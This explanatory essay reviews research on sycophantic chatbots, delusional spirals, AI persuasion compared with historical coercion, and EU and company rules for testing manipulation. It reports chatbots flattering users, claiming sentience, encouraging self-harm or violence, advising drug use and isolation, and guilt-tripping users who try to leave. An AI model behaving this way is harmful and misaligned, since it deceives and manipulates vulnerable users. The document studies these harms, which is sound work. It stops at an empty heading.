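The AI systems in those short experiments mostly had a side to argue for. A chatbot without one can also shift a user's beliefs a long way by repeatedly agreeing with them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

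A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up confidence in an unfounded belief. The suspected cause is usually sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their view of reality.

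Agreement can change a belief because it is normally evidence. If a friend who knows some physics says your theory works, you have a reason to be more confident, since she might have called it nonsense. A sycophantic chatbot would have praised the theory whether or not it worked, so its praise is not evidence, but it can still make you more confident if you don't know that.

### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

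Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether a spiral requires any faulty reasoning by the user. They modelled a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vaccine is dangerous, and who talks to a chatbot in rounds:

1. The user states an opinion. She picks it in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 70 per cent sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
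2. The chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial reply uses a fact picked at random. A sycophantic reply uses whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it is invented.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The user assumes every reply is impartial. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular, and a single number sets how often its replies are sycophantic.

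In the simulations, each fact has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it. The ratio is 1.5, so each fact that suggests danger multiplies the user's odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 1.5, and each fact that suggests safety divides them by 1.5.

Suppose that the vaccine is safe and the chatbot never invents anything. In this made-up run, the user starts undecided and happens to say in every round that she thinks the vaccine is dangerous.

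| Round | True facts available | Fact reported | Her confidence that the vaccine is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 50% |
| 1 | One for danger, one for safety | Danger | 60% |
| 2 | One for danger, one for safety | Danger | 69% |
| 3 | Two for safety | Safety | 60% |
| 4 | One for danger, one for safety | Danger | 69% |
| 5 | One for danger, one for safety | Danger | 77% |
| 6 | One for danger, one for safety | Danger | 84% |

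Seven of the twelve facts pointed to safety and five to danger. Anyone who saw all twelve would put the chance of danger at 31 per cent. Everything she heard was true and her arithmetic was correct, but she puts it at 84 per cent because she wrongly assumed she was hearing a random selection.

She was a little unlucky in the first few rounds, and after that the chatbot was more likely than not to support her false belief. When she says that the vaccine is dangerous, the chatbot can find a true fact to support her 64 per cent of the time, but when she says it is safe, she hears a fact suggesting danger only 16 per cent of the time. While she is undecided, these average out to 40 per cent, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the falsehood, she voices it so often that the next fact is more likely to support it than not. The sycophancy amplifies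 early luck in either direction, and many users in the model become very sure of the truth in the same way.

### Why honesty and warnings are not enough in the model

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. They counted a spiral as catastrophic if the user ever became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when just one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of conversations when every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts. A chatbot that invented facts at random, whatever the user had said, misled users less often.

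Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts reduced spirals, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased, for the reason the vaccine example shows. Warning the user that replies might be sycophantic helped a great deal. She then estimated from the conversation how often they were. When 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level, the sycophancy was regular enough for her to notice it and stop trusting the replies.

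Even with both remedies, some extra delusional spirals remained once a fifth of replies were sycophantic. Cherry-picked facts misled the warned user more than made-up ones did, perhaps because cherry-picking is harder to detect.

The paper's title makes the result for warned users sound worse than it is. If a user starts undecided and correctly understands how her source might behave, a standard theorem in probability implies that she will reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood at most about 1 per cent of the time, averaged over the kinds of source she considers possible. The very high rates come from users who reason perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Still, as Chandra and colleagues point out, a small increase matters when a product has a billion users. Real users may also respond less sensibly to a warning. Torres, for example, kept spiralling even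 after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

The model leaves out most of what a psychiatrist would ask about, including mood, sleep, drugs and loneliness. Its user weighs every fact correctly and keeps receiving new ones. She hears only from the chatbot, a degree of isolation that the Peking group cells and some religious groups had to work hard to create. A real user might have a sceptical sister who could break the loop. But a real user might also count the same fact twice when the chatbot rephrases it, which would speed up the spiral. Chandra and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, though they report that other values gave the same general pattern. The model is good evidence that agreement alone can produce a spiral, but it provides no evidence about how many people this happens to.

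### Inside the logs of 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined real conversations between people and chatbots. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they used social media, public announcements and word of mouth to invite people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to upload their conversations. More logs came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, and journalists referred some participants whose stories they had investigated.

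The final sample was 19 people with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, most conversations were with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers read logs and drew up 28 codes for things a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot is conscious. They had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, score every message from 0 to 10 for each code, with the three preceding messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. In a check of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time.

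| What the message contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restated what the user had said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presented itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot said that others admired the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

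Moore and colleagues also report that more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages were sycophantic (more than 80 per cent in another passage). They count restating what the user said as sycophantic, though therapists also do this and it needn't involve flattery. The 37.5 per cent figure is more informative. In one example, a chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

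After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may become affectionate. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages.

The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56 per cent of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm about 10 per cent. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence 17 per cent of the time and encouraged it 33 per cent, although one passage in the paper gives 17 per cent for encouragement. These percentages come from only 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages. One participant died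 by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

These rates don't apply to chatbot users in general, because people joined the study believing a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. All 19 participants therefore showed delusional thinking. Studying them can show what such cases look like but not how common they are, as with the fifteen former prisoners whom Schein and colleagues sought out.

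The sample can't show that the flattery caused the harm either, because Moore and colleagues did not code the chat logs of similar people who stayed well. Chatbots may flatter healthy heavy users just as much.

### Who keeps the spiral going?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed chat logs from 19 people, apparently almost the same set. They labelled each user and chatbot message as endorsing a delusion or not, then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones from either side, and how quickly that effect faded.

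| Earlier delusional messages from | Later delusional messages from | Average increase in the odds | Turns until the effect halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot | About 3 times | 2.5 |
| User | User | About 1.5 times | 2.4 |
| Chatbot | User | About 1.5 times | 0.8 |
| User | Chatbot | About 1.3 times | 0.5 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded fast, so its average was low. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect overall, which means the chatbot was not only echoing the user. Once a chatbot has called a theory revolutionary, that message becomes part of the text from which it generates its next reply, and the new reply tends to be consistent with it.

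The statistical model fitted the logs much worse when it assumed that the chatbot had no influence on the user. Mehta and colleagues caution that this is evidence about prediction and doesn't prove cause. In a conversation that stays on one topic for fifty messages, each message would resemble earlier ones even if neither side influenced the other. The labels are also imperfect, since human raters agreed with the AI labeller on only about two-thirds of the user messages it marked as delusional.

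Users did not necessarily believe what they typed. Some of the conversations seem to have begun as role-play or fiction, and a man who tells a chatbot that he is a prophet may be writing a story. His actions away from the screen are better evidence of what he believes. Torres cut off his family, which is hard to explain as role-play.

### How common are these conversations?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on much larger groups of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that this would be about 560,000 people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

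Sharma and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. They rated it severe when Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. The distortion most often came from Claude agreeing with what the user already believed, and in most of the patterns they found, it grew as the conversation went on.

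| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | A given week, reported October 2025 | 12–19 December 2025 |
| What the rater looked for | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in the user | A chatbot confirming delusions or making things up |
| Rate | 0.07% of users; 0.01% of messages | 0.076% of conversations |
| Who did the rating | OpenAI's own detection system | Claude, checked against human ratings |

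The two headline rates are almost identical only by coincidence. OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell, whether or not the chatbot had made them worse. Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot did something risky, including those with users who were well. Someone who seems unwell and has ten risky conversations in a week counts once in OpenAI's figure for users and could count ten times in Anthropic's.

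Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, in 0.048 per cent of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, because a person can act on a false belief without mentioning it to the chatbot.

Both companies were measuring their own products, and rare events are hard to count. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms from its system. Suppose that 300 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania and the system catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 400 others, the reported rate is 0.07 per cent, and most of the flagged users don't show these signs. In Anthropic's check, Claude's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time. But the scale had only four levels, so Claude could rate a moderate case as severe and still be within one level.

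Hundreds of millions of users will include many people who would have become psychotic anyway. Neither company had a comparison group, so their figures don't show how many cases chatbots cause.

### Illness, sleep, isolation or the chatbot

According to The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*, a Danish team searched the health records of about 54,000 people with mental illness. They found 181 notes mentioning chatbots, in the records of 126 patients. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that 38 of these patients may have been harmed, most often by worsened delusions (11 cases). The lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, said in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The number of such notes rose over time, but this could be because more patients used chatbots or more doctors asked about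 them.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project. About half came from the affected people, and most of the rest came from relatives and partners. Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in about half of those. Four relatives or friends reported a suicide.

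Apart from the chatbot, the leading explanation is prior illness. About 32 per cent of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but this is probably too low, because the form for people reporting on someone else had no question about diagnoses. Only 9 per cent of those reports mentioned one, compared with 55 per cent of reports by people writing about themselves.

In some cases the illness clearly came before the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who thought online media were sending him coded messages. He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and given him medication. The chatbot can't have caused a psychosis he already had, but it may have interfered with his recovery.

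It is harder to tell whether sleep loss and isolation are causes or effects of chatbot use. About 16 per cent of the reports to Morrin and colleagues mentioned lost sleep. People may lose sleep because they can't stop chatting, but mania also keeps people awake, which gives them more time to chat. Isolation appeared as an outcome in 57 per cent of the reports, but the most common reason people gave for using the chatbot was companionship. Some may already have been lonely and become lonelier.

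Most researchers expect several causes to combine. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and heavy use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several things that made the patient worse, but not the primary cause. Torres's case also has several possible causes. He had no earlier illness on record, but he was already taking ketamine, and on the chatbot's advice he took more of it and withdrew from his family.

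The timing of cases could help, because chatbots change with updates. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and the harms reported to Morrin and colleagues mostly began between April and September of that year. But the survey opened in August 2025, and people tend to report recent trouble. Fewer than half of the reports gave a date. More people were also using chatbots by then.

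All of this clinical evidence was collected after people were already ill or already felt harmed. Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow users forward in time. Such a study could record people's beliefs, sleep and social contact before heavy use began, to establish which changed first. It could also show how long the beliefs last. Only eight of the 185 reports mentioned recovery, but nobody followed up the others, so this is weak evidence of how many recovered.

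### The argument over "AI psychosis"

Newspapers and some researchers call all of this "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, points out that this is not an established diagnosis and that current evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, the philosophers Nielsen and Osler (2026) object that the term "AI psychosis" groups together people who need different treatment. A delusion about a chatbot could occur in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a brief psychotic episode. One published definition is so broad that it would cover worsening anxiety, which isn't psychosis. Nielsen and Osler also worry that users who fall in love with a chatbot, or pick up an odd belief from one, will hide it from their doctors for fear of being thought psychotic.

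Delusions about machines are not new either. In 1810 a doctor described a patient who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) makes a similar comparison with delusions shaped by earlier media. This history is a good reason to doubt that chatbots have produced a new disease. It is less reassuring about their effects, because a chatbot, unlike the air loom, can reply that the delusion is true.

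Nielsen and Osler also object to the term "AI-induced psychosis", which they compare to "job loss psychosis", because it assumes a simple cause. They argue that if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people, we might expect far more cases, given how many people use them. This is only evidence against a large effect. If ChatGPT caused psychosis in one in 100,000 of its about 900 million weekly users, that would be 9,000 people, who would be very hard to pick out among all those who become psychotic for other reasons.

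Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom without implying a diagnosis. This seems a better term for research, although it still covers people who merely told a chatbot about their delusions. Nielsen and Osler themselves see pressure on the companies as one reason to keep the more alarming phrase. By their account, public criticism led OpenAI to make ChatGPT less agreeable. Users then complained that it had become cold, and within weeks the company made it friendlier again.

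## What coercion research can and cannot tell us about chatbots

Eugene Torres cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice, whereas the Chinese authorities had to imprison people to isolate them that thoroughly. What happened to those prisoners is not a reliable guide to what chatbots will do, because a prisoner in Peking faced many pressures at once and a chatbot can create only some of them. Others may already be present in a user's life.

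### Which pressures carry over

| Condition | Can a chatbot create it? | Might a user already have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | No | Yes, in a prison, a hospital ward or an abusive home |
| Sleep loss | Only by holding someone's interest late into the night | Yes, from shift work, a new baby or mania |
| Isolation | Partly, by taking up time or advising the user to avoid people | Yes, since many people turn to chatbots because they are lonely |
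| Control of information | Only inside the conversation | Yes, if the user already distrusts other sources |
| A unanimous group | Not alone, though several AI personas could imitate one | Yes, if everyone the user talks to agrees |
| Punishment | Barely, by turning cold or disapproving, unless it can act on the user's files or accounts | Yes, if someone in the user's life punishes dissent |
| Repetition | Yes, without tiring | Yes, if friends and news feeds repeat the same claim |
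| Personal knowledge | Yes, by asking questions and storing the answers | Yes, if it can already read the user's email or old chats |
| Trust | Yes, by being useful | Yes, many users trust it from the start |

Confinement and punishment best explain why prisoners signed what their captors wanted, and most chatbot users face neither. A chatbot can most easily repeat claims, draw on personal information and build trust, none of which requires force. We can learn little about these methods from prisoners, because nobody studied the methods separately from captivity.

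Lists of manipulative tactics can hide this difference. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) includes "exploitative cult tactics" among its unethical techniques, such as overwhelming affection followed by isolation, manipulated information and sleep deprivation. A chatbot can imitate a cult recruiter's affectionate messages in seconds, but it can't take users to a remote farmhouse or keep them awake after they put down the phone.

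AI may make it easier to imitate the unanimous group in Asch's experiments. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) worry that people will split into "dyadic bubbles", each made up of one person and one AI with their own standards of truth. They also imagine groups with many AIs and only one human. That human would be in much the same position as Asch's student, but we can't infer from Asch's results whether people would conform to a group they knew to be machines.

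### The reassuring argument

People who doubt that chatbots are dangerous can build a tidy argument from the Chinese prisons and camps:

1. The Chinese controlled their prisoners' food, sleep, company and news.
2. Even so, they rarely converted anyone for good.
3. A chatbot has far less control over a user than a jailer has over a prisoner.
4. The less control someone has over you, the less they can change your beliefs.
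5. So chatbots will rarely convert anyone for good.

Conversions were rare if "conversion" means switching loyalty to Communism, but several of the Western civilians kept new beliefs about their own guilt for years. Nobody measured the soldiers' opinions on a scale. If their average opinion of Communism had risen by 2 points out of 100, an Army psychiatrist would still have judged them unconverted. A change of about that size remained ten months after a 14-minute conversation with an AI. The argument's conclusion could therefore be true even if chatbots shift many opinions slightly.

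The weakest premise is that less control means less influence. Kassin and Kiechel had no control over their students' food or sleep, but one witness's false account convinced about half of them that they had hit the wrong key. The students believed the witness because she had no obvious reason to lie. A prisoner is much less likely to believe his captor, even though the captor has enormous control over him.

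### Trust and skill

A person under open coercion knows he is dealing with an enemy. A prisoner whose captors beat him for disagreeing has good reason to distrust their next lecture, and some of the men who complied most came home more hostile to Communism than before. A chatbot user goes to the assistant for help, and it has probably given him correct answers to practical questions, such as how to fix a spreadsheet or a boiler. On Kelman's account, beliefs adopted from a credible source can persist after the source is gone, while a jailer gets mostly compliance.

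Trust that a chatbot earns by being useful can disappear when its advice turns out to be bad. In the puzzle experiment by Jones and colleagues, people mostly stopped following the unreliable assistant once they saw the right answers. The same should happen with bad advice about a boiler. It is much less likely when a user asks whether his wife is plotting against him or whether his theory of physics is correct, since nobody supplies the right answer afterwards.

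The Chinese captors in Korea were also few and often clumsy. If they failed because they lacked staff and knowledge, we can learn little from their failure about a system that has enough of both.

However, the Peking cells had plenty of staff, and lasting change still seems to have been the exception. Greater skill would presumably have helped, but perhaps not enormously. The AI that beat the coached debaters won by about 4 points, and it lost that lead when it had to write at a human pace.

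### A billion users and a single act

A rate of belief change too low to notice in a prison camp can matter a great deal in a product with a billion users. If a chatbot gave one in 10,000 of those users a lasting and harmful false belief, it would affect 100,000 people. Yet at that rate, an experiment with 3,000 participants would have about a 74 per cent chance of including no one who was affected.

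This objection is sound, but people often make mistakes when they multiply a small effect by a large number of users. Bocconi University notes in an article on AI persuasion that a 5-point swing across millions of voters can decide an election. But a 5-point shift on an agreement scale is not a 5-point shift in votes, because someone who moves from 20 to 25 out of 100 still opposes the policy. Changes in different directions also cancel out, so if 100,000 people each developed a different delusion, the harm would be medical rather than electoral. The same multiplication applies to a chatbot's benefits, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories.

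Much of the harm a manipulator can do requires no lasting belief. A person only has to trust a false message long enough to transfer his savings or hand over a password. The airmen's germ-warfare confessions were useful to Chinese propaganda regardless of what the airmen believed when they got home.

Captors routinely got captives to comply, so the older evidence is not reassuring. But they relied largely on threats they could carry out, and an ordinary chatbot can't carry out threats. In the Google DeepMind study, instructing the AI to use pressure tactics did not clearly increase petition signatures, donations or real-money investments. Participants risked little in any of these, so it is hard to say what the tactics would do when someone could lose their savings.

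### Leaving, and asking someone else

A user can protect himself in ways no prisoner could, by closing the app, sleeping on a decision or asking his sister what she thinks.

Some companion chatbots respond to goodbyes with guilt-inducing messages, which make leaving a little harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) analysed 1,200 real farewells on the most-downloaded companion apps and tested the tactic in four experiments. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), the bots used at least one manipulative tactic in more than 37 per cent of conversations in which users said they were leaving. An earlier study by De Freitas found that about half the users of one such app, Replika, had a romantic relationship with their companion. For them, leaving for good would mean losing a partner, which is an exit cost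 of the kind Zablocki described in religious groups, though it is far from physical confinement.

Consulting other people helps only if the user does it and they disagree with the chatbot. Someone who is embarrassed about his conversations may tell nobody. A second chatbot that also tends to agree with users would be little help. *LLM Wardens* (2026) discusses having a third party oversee persuasive conversations, which could help users who would never think to ask for a second opinion.

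Freedom to leave also affects who stays. Most of Barker's workshop guests went home, and presumably many users who find a chatbot's flattery tiresome stop using it. Those who remain in very long conversations are likely to be the ones the chatbot suits best. Being able to leave may therefore protect most people but do little for a minority, and an average across all users would hide that minority.

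Counting conversions could also miss a slower effect. Pollak and colleagues suggest that chatbots may matter more for changing how people form beliefs than for changing any single belief, an effect they call "epistemic drift". A user who gradually stops checking what the chatbot tells him has drifted, even if he never adopts a strange idea. Epistemic drift is still largely a hypothesis, but it has a parallel in Peking, where the prisoners who sincerely confessed had first adopted their cellmates' standard for what counted as spying.

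### The alarming argument

Other people draw the opposite lesson from the same history. On their view, the Chinese rewrote prisoners' minds, so someone with the right technique can rewrite a mind. An AI will understand psychology better than any interrogator did, so it will be able to do this to anyone. In an interview by Frances and Pierre (2026), the psychiatrist Allen Frances describes chatbots as a propaganda tool "powerful beyond the wildest imaginings of Bernays and the furthest reach of Goebbels". (Edward Bernays wrote the 1928 book *Propaganda*.)

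The argument starts from the fact that coercion did not give people new minds in these cases. Even the prisoners who changed most were reinterpreting their own pasts. Cameron, who tried hardest to erase a mind and write a new one, did the first but not the second.

It also attributes the captors' power to their technique, when that power came mostly from controlling everything a prisoner needed. A chatbot has no cell or guards, whatever psychological knowledge it draws on. Goebbels similarly had a police state to silence anyone who contradicted him.

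The false-confession experiments are a good reason to worry about chatbots that confidently supply false evidence. This worry is more modest than a fear of brainwashing and doesn't depend on it.

### Lemov and hyper-persuasion

Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science at Harvard, argues in *The Instability of Truth* (2025) that brainwashing is real and still common. Several other recent historians of the subject are uneasy about the word, as Krishnan notes in a New Yorker review. According to Publishers Weekly (2024), Lemov finds a template for brainwashing in the Korean War camps, where physical trauma and disorientation came before indoctrination, and then traces it through religious cults to social-media algorithms.

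In a Harvard Gazette interview, Lemov describes how this works online. Someone scrolling through bad news is shocked repeatedly until he is disoriented. His feed then narrows to certain sources, which she compares to the way a cult or prison controls people's surroundings. The messages also fit him personally, because companies hold so much information about him, and an AI companion may know his psychological make-up. She calls this "hyper-persuasion". In *Von ‹harter› zu ‹sanfter› Gehirnwäsche* (Lemov, Kennaway and Bösel, 2025), she contrasts it with mid-twentieth-century persuasion, which addressed a shapeless mass.

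Lemov used to separate "hard" brainwashing, as in prison camps, from "soft" kinds such as social media. She gave up the strict distinction partly because former cult members had experienced both, and their stories often depended on something as ordinary as which bus stop they had been standing at. She looks for ordinary details in the camps too. Morris Wills, a soldier she describes, arrived in Korea untrained and threw his ration of lima beans overboard because he didn't like them. As a prisoner he lost half his body weight and could not stop thinking about those beans. He was one of the 21 prisoners who chose China, and he came back in 1965.

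Wills's story shows how hunger can take over a man's attention, but it has little in common with a news feed. Lemov says both involve coercion combined with persuasion, yet she also says that people expose themselves to their feeds voluntarily. Users may find it hard to stop, which is a real problem, but nobody penalizes them for stopping. A reviewer excerpted on Book Marks' page for *The Instability of Truth* objects that Lemov's emphasis on trauma makes brainwashing an unhelpful concept for describing what social media does to its users. That seems right for most users, but less clearly so for a bereaved person who talks to an AI companion every night, because the companion has access to both the person's distress and the details behind it.

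Researchers can test the claim about targeting. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training and instructing the models to persuade made them more persuasive than tailoring messages to the individual did. But the participants were discussing politics with an unfamiliar system, so the result may not apply to a companion chatbot that a user has confided in for months.

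Lemov's claim that "brainwashing erases itself", meaning that people often don't recognise it while it is happening, is harder to test. If she is right, people who deny having been brainwashed can count as examples just as much as people who complain of it. She also told the Gazette that there is no protection against brainwashing, because it works on the emotions. The soldiers who came home unconverted and the 90 per cent of workshop guests who never joined are strong evidence against that.

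### Is superhuman persuasion possible?

People on internet forums about AI risk have long argued over whether an AI could become far more persuasive than any human. They often misunderstand each other because some are imagining a better salesman, while others are imagining a string of words that could make anyone do anything.

Sceptics argue that intelligence can't always make up for limited means. A brilliant chess program that starts with half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player, and a chatbot has little to work with except words. Much everyday persuasion is a trade, in which an employer offers money or a friend offers company. They also doubt that persuasion can get very powerful, because famous leaders seldom repeated their success in a different setting and may have owed much of it to timing.

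Their opponents see no reason why the best human persuader should mark the limit, any more than the coldest winter in ancient Athens marked the lowest possible temperature. Different persuaders also succeed with different people, so a system that could imitate the right one for each listener would outperform any one of them without using a new technique. It could even practice its arguments on a simulation of the listener.

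One man ran an informal test with human persuaders on Manifold, a play-money prediction site. He promised to try very hard to settle a bet as "no" and invited other users to talk him into "yes". He gave in after a month, a lot of pestering, and about $4,000 in donations to charity. He complied, but it isn't clear that his beliefs changed. An AI with a budget could presumably have done the same, but its success would be weak evidence that its arguments were persuasive.

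The 2026 experiments on British policy settle part of the dispute, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls their results "definitive". AI is already "superhuman" if that means better than expert humans at changing opinions by text. But just over half of the people who initially opposed a position still didn't support it after talking to the AI, so this ability is far from control over what people think.

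Research on prisoners found that captors with limited skill converted few of the people they controlled. We can't infer from this how far a much better arguer could change the beliefs of people it doesn't control.

### When a human coercer uses AI

A person who already has power over someone can use AI against them. An abusive husband, a trafficker or an interrogator can lock the door, take away the phone and carry out threats. The victim may never see the app and can't close it. The confinement and punishment are real, so the older research on coercion applies directly.

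AI could supply the labour that coercers usually lack. The Peking cell needed a roomful of people to keep up the pressure day and night, and a husband who coerces his wife can't keep it up while he sleeps. An AI system can search her messages around the clock and draft accusations based on her diary. A group leader could require members to confess to a chatbot every evening, and learn of doubts they would have hidden from each other.

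A coercer can also use AI to produce false evidence. For example, he can generate a recording of his victim saying something she never said, then use it to make her distrust her own memory. If he has also cut her off from friends, she has nobody to ask whether the recording sounds like her.

Researchers can't ethically run this as an experiment, but the prison studies suggest that most victims would comply and many would go on disagreeing in private. Some would come to doubt themselves, particularly about their own past. Much of that doubt would probably fade once they were safe and could check things with people they trusted, but by then the coercer may already have the confession, the money or custody of the children.

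In these cases the user is the coercer. The AI could help him put pressure on someone else without manipulating or pressuring him, by politely and accurately doing everything he asks.

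## How to test an AI system for manipulation

Regulators and AI companies already have rules about manipulation, and a test is most useful if it helps people apply them. The rules differ on whether tactics, changed beliefs, changed behaviour or harm matter, so a test has to measure more than how much beliefs change.

### What the rules cover

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The conditions are cumulative, as the German regulator's guide, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, points out. In outline, a system breaks the rule only if all of these hold:

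- It uses such a technique.
- The technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, or has that aim.
- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Even a large change in belief is therefore not enough. Testing the third condition also requires a comparison group, because the condition concerns what the person would have done without the technique. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

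The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. It could therefore cover sycophancy that a company created by accident. But the word "purposefully" in the ban leaves room to argue that unintended flattery is not a manipulative technique. A second clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Someone who is lonely or hasn't slept doesn't obviously fit any of these categories.

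The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that need particular attention, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Companies that sign must write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they must also send the EU's AI Office a report on these risks before they release a model.

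Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Only harm beyond what would occur without generative AI counts. Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure for "substantially".

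| Rule | Tactics | Belief | Behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Required | Not enough alone | Required, as an aim or an effect | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| EU Code of Practice | Part of the risk scenario | Can count | Can count | Harm on a large scale |
| Google's threshold | The capability matters, whether or not the model uses it unprompted | Required | Required | Severe harm, as a reasonable expectation |

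Google also sets "alert thresholds", which a model should pass before it reaches the real threshold. If a model passes an alert threshold, Google may move that alert threshold as long as it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the real threshold. This is reasonable if the alert threshold was badly set, but it also lets a company change the threshold after seeing the result. Publishing the alert threshold before the test would help guard against this.

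A bigger gap is that Google classes manipulation as misuse, in which a bad actor uses the model to do harm. A delusional spiral involves no bad actor, so a model could stay below the threshold and still reinforce a user's delusions, although Google's other safety policies may cover this.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk, but the April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and some mental health emergencies to its standard tests of new models. Those tests score the model's replies but don't measure how users respond to them.

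Companies publish test results for a new model in a document called a model card or system card. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, and a safety report of November 2025, included results on how far the model changed people's beliefs and actions. The figures on how often it used pressure tactics came later, in the paper by Akbulut and colleagues, so someone who read only the card would not have seen them.

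### Asking about belief in private

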